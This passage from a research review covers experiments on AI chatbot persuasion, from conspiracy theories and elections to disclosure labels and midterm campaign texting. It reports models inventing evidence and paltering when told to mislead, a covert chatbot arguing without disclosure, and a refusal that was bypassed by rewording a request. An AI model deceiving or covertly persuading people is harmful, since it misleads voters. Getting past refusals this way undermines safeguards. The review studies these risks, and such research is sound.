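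The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The table shows how many points, on a 0–100 scale, belief moved in the direction the model argued. A claim counts as false if the automated fact-checker scored it below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed (first experiment) | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
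| GPT-4o, standard (second) | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate (third) | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (fourth) | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 (fourth) | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (fourth) | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. The small differences between promoting and debunking in the first two experiments could be due to chance. Claude and Grok changed people's beliefs more when arguing for a theory, and Gemini when arguing against one. Gemini made the largest share of false claims but had the smallest effect of the three, so more lying did not go with more persuasion. This comparison covers only these models, which differ in many other ways.

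The experiments had no group that chatted about a neutral topic. The researchers assumed that such a chat would hardly change beliefs like these, as earlier studies had found. But the gap between the two randomly assigned groups, 25.7 points in the first experiment, doesn't depend on that assumption.

In the first experiment, people also liked the misleading model better. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model, found it less adversarial, and gained more trust in AI. One likely reason is that they had chosen a theory they half believed, so the debunking model had to contradict them.

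Truth did produce large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. Perhaps this is because a single decisive fact can disprove a theory, while suggestive evidence can only make it seem more likely.

### Corrections and public posts

After the misleading conversations, the researchers told people that the AI had probably given them false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below where it had started.

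The correction came within minutes, from a model that had the whole conversation and the persuader's instructions, and it went to people who had just learned that they had been misled. Few real corrections would have such good conditions, and someone misled by a chatbot at home may never find out.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a conversation against the theory, the share of people who would probably publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. Conversations in favour of a theory raised the share who would publish a supporting post by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither quite statistically significant, and made no clear difference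 with Gemini.

So people became more willing to believe a conspiracy theory than to argue for it in public. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people were cautious about sharing something that might be false because doing so can damage their reputation. If so, the protection would be weaker among people whose friends already accept the theory, and it could erode if a demagogue made the theory respectable. Nobody published a post, but the researchers cite evidence that stated intentions to share are a reasonable guide to what people do.

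### Whether people notice false claims

The contest between AI and expert human persuaders is a more direct test of whether audiences can detect inaccuracy. After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked persuadees whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so differences in accuracy accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in whether people felt lied to.

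Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot, and about equally to persuasion. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, while the total number of claims accounted for 89%. If people had been discounting the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

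The question was about lying, so a persuadee who noticed an error but thought it an honest mistake might have said no. The researchers also did not randomly vary how many claims were false. Still, the result is unsurprising, because false claims can be hard to spot. A voter who reads that a flood barrier in another town cost £40 million can't tell from the sentence whether that is true, and few people look up a figure during a conversation.

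### Telling the model to be accurate

If audiences can't filter out false claims, developers might be able to stop models from making them. In their third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o always to use accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a conspiracy theory had about 60% less effect than in the second experiment (4.6 points, down from 11.9), while the effect of debunking didn't change significantly. Participants weren't randomly assigned between the two experiments, and those in the third were about eleven years younger on average. Within the third experiment, though, they were randomly assigned, which supports the finding that truthful debunking worked better than truthful promotion.

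Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. This happened 14.8% of the time, often because it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The average effect *x* in the rest must therefore satisfy

0.852 × x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55,

which gives about 7.8 points. Even when the model did as it was told, the instruction seems to have removed about a third of its effect.

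The remaining 7.8 points came mostly from true statements that together gave a false impression, which psychologists call paltering. A chatbot arguing that officials had poisoned a reservoir might correctly report that they kept a document about the reservoir secret and that two inspectors resigned, but leave out that the document was about a leaking pipe. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find no errors. Clyde Miller called this technique card stacking in 1937.

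OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the other model in the fourth experiment, behaved as though it had already been told to be accurate, even though the prompt allowed it to invent evidence. It argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5%, and explicitly declined in 15.6%. As a result, people it was supposed to persuade of a theory ended up believing it 14.0 points less. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied between 88% and 97% of the time. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but most leading developers had not done so at the time of the experiment.

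### Labels, disclosures and warnings

Other protections tell the audience something about the model instead of changing it. The simplest is a label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans persuasive messages about public policies. Each person saw a label naming an AI as the author, a label naming a human, or no label.

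Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested disclosure labels in chatbot conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to the same chatbot, which used the information prompt from the *Science* study to argue for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw an official EU "AI generated" badge on a card before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third group's card also stated the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including an instruction to hide its persuasive goal. Everyone who saw a card had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds.

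Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans to test a short general warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. GPT-4.1 then argued about housing in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions in the second. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take.

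| Protection | Change in persuasive effect (points on a 0–100 scale) | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| AI label on a written message | No significant change | – |
| AI label on a chatbot | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.1 |
| AI label plus purpose and instructions | −6.8 | −9.2 to −4.4 |
| General warning, first experiment | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.7 |
| General warning, second experiment | −3.2 | −6.5 to 0.0 |
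| General warning plus the model's side | −3.5 | −6.9 to −0.1 |

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions roughly halved its persuasive effect, from 12.6 points without any disclosure to 6.3. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had chosen 60 issues on which AI had already proved persuasive, and the disclosure reduced the estimated effect on all of them.

Orchinik and Rand estimate that their warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, give or take about 11 percentage points. That figure is less certain than it looks. Their pooled estimate is a reduction of 2.1 points, and people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which implies a reduction of only about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently. Also, the model usually argued against people's initial view, so part of the 8.4 points may be the usual drift of extreme answers back towards the middle,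 which no warning could prevent.

### Why the purpose matters more than the author

Labels failed even though most people noticed them. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 94.6% of people who saw a label believed it, and 97.8% of those who saw only the badge in the chatbot experiment remembered it afterwards. But people in the chatbot experiment didn't need the badge to know they were talking to an AI, since 98–99% in each of the three groups, including the one without a label, said they had been.

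Knowing that an AI wrote a message also doesn't help people much in deciding whether to trust it. In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*) found that debunking worked even when people thought the AI was human. Whether the author is an AI or a human may matter more on some subjects. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*) concluded that chatbots reduced these beliefs despite being perceived as AI.

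Knowing why a message was written is more useful than knowing how it was produced. A voter has no reason to read a leaflet against the flood barrier differently because it came off a laser printer, but if she learns that a construction firm's rival paid for it, she may ask what it leaves out. Psychologists use the term persuasion knowledge for this effect, in which people who recognise an attempt to persuade them start looking for flaws in it. People who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing against it more in their heads and rated it as colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also didn't leave the conversation early, and on average they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure.

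This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing only after measuring attitudes. Their card also gave people several pieces of information at once, including that somebody had told the chatbot to hide its goal, which may have put them off more than the goal itself. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did not mention any concealment and still worked, and adding which side the model was on made no significant difference. So a reminder that the chatbot might have a motive may be enough.

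Another possibility is that people who read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion don't want to admit that it succeeded. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment partly addresses this, because one of its five measures was a choice of which of two organisations should receive $100. The other four were ordinary survey questions.

### What the protections cost

A warning that lowers people's trust in AI may make them more resistant to accurate chatbots as well as misleading ones. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the chatbot argued for the conspiracy theory or against it.

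DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, measured how much one kind of warning weakens truthful persuasion. They told GPT-4.1 to stay truthful and had it talk to 2,144 Americans who held economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some people first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, beside a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, the share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% without the warning to 22.1% with it.

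That message was a partisan attack, and a milder message about bias that AI companies try to correct did significantly less harm. Orchinik and Rand's neutral warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. But they tested it only on political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so it could have made people more discerning or just harder to persuade of anything. To find out, researchers would have to give the same warning before truthful and misleading conversations and compare how much less persuasive each became. Of the protections discussed here, only the instruction to be accurate has been tested this way, and it weakened arguments for conspiracy theories far more than arguments against them.

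Disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. A campaign that operates openly could be required to publish its instructions, but an operator posing as an ordinary voter on a messaging app would ignore the requirement. Even a legitimate campaign has a reason to avoid disclosure, because people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign.

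A school, an election authority or a messaging app could issue general warnings without the operator's cooperation. School lessons in the propaganda devices did not reliably protect people in the 1930s, but the recent warnings had the advantage of appearing just before the conversation. Such warnings might lose their effect as people get used to them, a risk Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise about their own disclosure.

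A covert operator can also get around a model's refusals by rewording the request. While preparing their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that their OpenAI model refused to argue for a flat tax in five of ten trials. After they replaced "higher taxes for lower-income individuals" with a milder phrase, the model complied in all ten.

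## From experiments to public opinion

A persuader that has a large effect in paid conversations can still have only a small effect on a population, depending on how many people it reaches and how long the effect lasts.

### Chatbots arguing for candidates

In December 2025, *Nature* published *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, in which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates shortly before real elections. The contests were Kamala Harris against Donald Trump in the United States in 2024, and Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre in Canada and Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki in Poland, both in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release about the paper.

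The American experiment had 2,306 participants, who said how likely they were to vote for Harris and for Trump and explained their preference in writing. The researchers gave each participant's explanation to a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. They told the chatbot to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the participant's views. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them. The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

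Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her on a 0–100 scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this at roughly four times the average effect of advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, people who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by up to 10 points. Chatbots that argued for a candidate people already preferred strengthened their support only slightly.

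Some participants also changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, one of the paper's senior authors, told the news agency AFP that about one in 25 people in the United States switched, and roughly one in ten in Canada and Poland. He added that voting intentions "aren't the same as actual votes" (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). The American effect may have been smaller because voters there had already heard so much about Trump, but the three experiments differed in too many ways to confirm this.

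Chatbots were more persuasive when they talked about policy than when they talked about the candidates' personalities, and far less persuasive when they had to argue without facts. Information therefore seems to work better than other strategies for candidates as well as for policies. However, some of the claims were inaccurate, and in all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the other candidate.

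Rand thinks this is probably because the models reproduce patterns in their training text, since other studies have found that right-leaning content online tends to be less accurate. In a commentary on the paper, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn of chatbots "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A party could therefore spread more false claims than its rival even if both used the same model and prompt.

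### How much remains after months

A month later, about a third of the effect in the American study remained. For Trump supporters who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, that would be a little over one point. In the *Science* study of British adults, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments comparing AI with expert human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited every persuadee to answer again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people did so, five to ten months after their conversations. The table shows the effects on this group, in points on the 0–100 scale.

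| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect 5–10 months later | Margin of error (later effect) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

Only AI's effect was still detectable, and its lead over the humans had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the fundraising experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the earlier conversations with AI nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

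The researchers registered their plans for the main experiments in advance, but not for this follow-up, and people who answer a survey ten months later may differ from those who don't. But people who had talked to AI and people who had talked to humans were about equally likely to return, and AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for those who did not return.

AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect over time as the humans did. The researchers had considered that AI's effect might fade faster, because its long, rapid messages may leave people little time to think of objections. Psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

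Most of the fading seems to happen early. If the British effect had kept shrinking at its first-month rate, only about 1% would have remained after five months. In the later experiments 14% remained, which suggests that a small part of the change is fairly stable, although the two studies used different models and issues.

Timing therefore matters for a campaign. A conversation in the week before an election might still have most of its effect on polling day, while the same conversation the previous winter might have very little. Kalla and Broockman similarly found that the effects of early contact in ordinary campaigning had faded before people voted.

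### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

All these conversations began because a researcher arranged them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to the everyday use of an assistant. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- The covert group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so.
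- The control group had an unmodified chatbot.
- The overt group had the unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a two-choice question about the policy, the difference was 1 percentage point for the covert chatbot and 21 for the open conversation. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the attitude shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The 9-point shift is similar to those in other experiments, so unusually stubborn participants don't explain the covert chatbot's failure.

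The covert effect was about 9% of the overt one, which could have at least two explanations. Covert persuasion might work well but rarely get an opportunity, if one person in eleven had the equivalent of a full persuasive conversation and the policy never came up with the others. Or it might be weak even when there is an opportunity, if the chatbot argued with everyone but moved them only a tenth as far, perhaps because a few remarks in the middle of another task are easy to ignore.

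The timing of the measurements may also have widened the gap. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade than any effect the covert chatbot had in the first week.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment is strong evidence against the common fear that an assistant could transform people's opinions in a couple of months by slipping arguments into its answers. It measured this directly, with random assignment and in a far more natural setting than a paid debate.

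We can infer less from the experiment about assistants that behave differently. A company could have its chatbot raise a subject unprompted, though users might notice and complain. It could also slant answers on dozens of subjects for years. The experiment covered a policy people already had views on, so the effect might be larger for a new subject, or when a voter asks her assistant which candidate to choose. Even a shift of one person in a hundred could be important across all users of a popular assistant.

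### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

A persuader can only change the minds of people who receive the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure acceptance, because they pay participants to receive the message.

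The American midterm elections of November 2026 give some idea of how hard the first step is. Several campaigns used language models to exchange text messages with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns give these systems approved material and instructions, and the systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. The systems record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

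A human usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Most voters don't reply. Vector Political, a firm that specialises in this work, reported that more than 3 million texts led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per hundred texts.

These figures count conversations, so they don't show whether anyone changed their mind. But they can be combined with the average effect of AI in the contest with human persuaders:

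average effect per text = conversations / texts × effect per conversation

= 35,000 / 3,000,000 × 12.9 ≈ 0.15 points.

Using the 1.9 points that remained after five to ten months gives about 0.02. The next table shows the average under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Average effect per text (points on a 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Firm's figures, immediate effect | 0.15 |
| Firm's figures, effect after 5–10 months | 0.02 |
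| Each conversation is twice as persuasive | 0.30 |
| Ten times as many conversations | 1.5 |
| Every text leads to a conversation | 12.9 |

Doubling the AI's persuasiveness would add only 0.15 points to the average, while getting everyone to talk to it would multiply the average by 86. A campaign can therefore gain much more by increasing the number of conversations than by using a slightly more persuasive model.

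The calculation is only illustrative. The 12.9 points come from British adults who had agreed to discuss policy and typically did so for about 14 minutes. Exchanges with a campaign are probably shorter. A partner at Vector Political told KERA News that 10–20% of people who reply go on to exchange ten or more texts. If only a fifth of the conversations had the full effect and the rest had none, the average would fall to 0.03 points. But campaigns often text the same person several times. If the 3 million texts went to 1 million people, the average effect per person would be about 0.45 points.

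Reply rates are also uncertain. The same partner put them at 5–10%, which seems high compared with the firm's own count of conversations, although the two figures may measure different things. Firms that sell the service have a reason to emphasise the higher figure. Tadepalli's blog post *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters responded.

Phone calls did even worse in 2024. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* describes a system that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes for Matthew Diemer, a congressional candidate in Ohio. Nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice introduce itself as an AI volunteer.

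AI does make it easier to hold the conversations. If each of the 35,000 text conversations had lasted 14 minutes, human volunteers would have needed about 8,200 hours, or a year of full-time work for four people. A campaign that couldn't find those volunteers can now use AI to answer every voter who replies, but voters still have to choose to reply.

### Why the election result can't settle the question

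Advertising was a much larger use of AI in the midterms. By the last weekend before the vote, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had identified close to 300 AI-generated advertisements backed by more than $187 million. The equivalent amount for 2024 was about $50,000. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that Republicans sponsored most of the advertisements and that the Democrats won decisively.

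One of the advertisements showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won. Many of the other advertisements also used altered pictures or scenes too absurd to believe, and voters may have found them manipulative.

An election result alone can't show that AI persuasion failed, because an election has no control group. If a candidate runs AI advertisements and loses by six points, nobody can observe whether she would have lost by five or by eight without them. Voters also respond to the state of the country, ordinary advertisements and the other side's campaign. And a party may spend most where it expects to struggle, which would make its advertisements look harmful even if they helped a little.

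In a more careful version of the argument, Tadepalli reasons that if AI messages had been changing minds late in the campaign, the side using them most should have done better than the polls predicted. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This counts against a very large effect. But polls can be wrong for other reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will vote, and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point gain for the Republicans.

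The advertisements are also a poor test of what the experiments measured. An AI-generated video can't answer a viewer's objections or supply 37 facts on request. It is an ordinary advertisement made with new tools, so we might expect its effect to be as small as that of other advertisements.

A campaign could find out much more by choosing at random which voters receive AI texts. Researchers could then survey everyone on the list and check public records to see who had voted. Comparing everyone who was sent texts, including those who never replied, with those who weren't would measure the campaign's effect on all the voters it tried to reach. Kalla and Broockman's field experiments measured the effects of ordinary campaigning in this way.

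Foreign influence operations seem to have reached few voters either. CNA describes three China-linked groups of accounts on X that got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger spread more than 150,000 posts through more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 automated ones. Its targets also included Israel and the coming French elections, so influencing a single result in the United States may not be the main aim of such operations.

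An election result also doesn't measure slower changes. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the greater danger may be a gradual loss of trust in institutions. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. This could happen even if no fake won votes for the side that made it.

### Whether exposure is the bottleneck

Tadepalli explains the gap between experiments and elections by saying that AI can win arguments but can't make people listen. Study participants volunteer their attention, read long and detailed replies, and tend to trust the source. Their willingness to take part may also mean they don't hold their views very strongly. A canvasser at the door or an unknown account on social media has none of these advantages.

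He supports this with OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also argues that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into influence. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose results are among the most alarming, acknowledge that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. The worked example supports this, as does the field experiment if the policy rarely came up.

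But Tadepalli's evidence doesn't establish his further claim that success in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. He mostly cites elections and social media campaigns in which nobody measured the effect of AI on individual opinions, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

A small effect can still decide a close election. A candidate who is behind by 0.2 percentage points would win if slightly more than one voter in a thousand switched to her from her opponent. But persuading that many voters by text message may be difficult. If one in 25 of Vector Political's 35,000 conversations changed how someone intended to vote, as in the American experiment, there would be about 1,400 switches, or one for every 2,100 texts. The campaign would need to text people repeatedly or get more of them to reply, and its opponent could use the same technology.

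Repeated contact might also make the effects build up. Suppose that a voter has a conversation worth 12.9 points every month, and a third of whatever has built up survives until the next one. The effect measured just after each conversation would then level off at

12.9 / (1 − 1/3) ≈ 19 points,

only half as much again as the effect of one conversation. But if each conversation left behind a permanent 1.9 points, a year of them would leave about 23 points even after the temporary part had faded. Both sums are probably too generous, since the later conversations would repeat many of the same arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. Kalla's eight weeks of covert argument are a warning against assuming that effects build up easily, but they may have included few arguments per person.

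The growing use of assistants is the most serious challenge to the exposure argument. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they start the conversations themselves, so the company behind a popular assistant does not have to find a way to reach them. It could also influence opinion without intending to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, people who talked to a chatbot with no instruction to take a side moved by 0.37 points on a scale from −5 to 5 (equivalent to 3.7 points on a 0–100 scale), compared with a control group. This short-term effect comes from one experiment, but it suggests that an assistant can shift opinions even when it is supposed to be neutral.

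*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a possible future AI that influences a person's allies and social media as well as the person, until it affects almost all the information they see. Ignoring a text message would not be enough to avoid this kind of persuasion. This is a prediction about much more powerful systems, and the midterms offer little evidence for or against it.

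Some campaigns may have gone undetected. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that authorities may have quietly stopped some attempts to influence the midterms, that others may come to light much later, and that targeted people have a reason to keep quiet. Messages in private apps are especially hard to track. OpenAI and others describe only the operations they caught, and clumsy operations are probably easier to catch.

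A list of failed campaigns therefore can't show that all campaigns fail. But the possibility of hidden campaigns isn't evidence that any succeeded. A campaign still has to reach many people to change many votes, and the more people it reaches, the more likely someone is to notice and report it.
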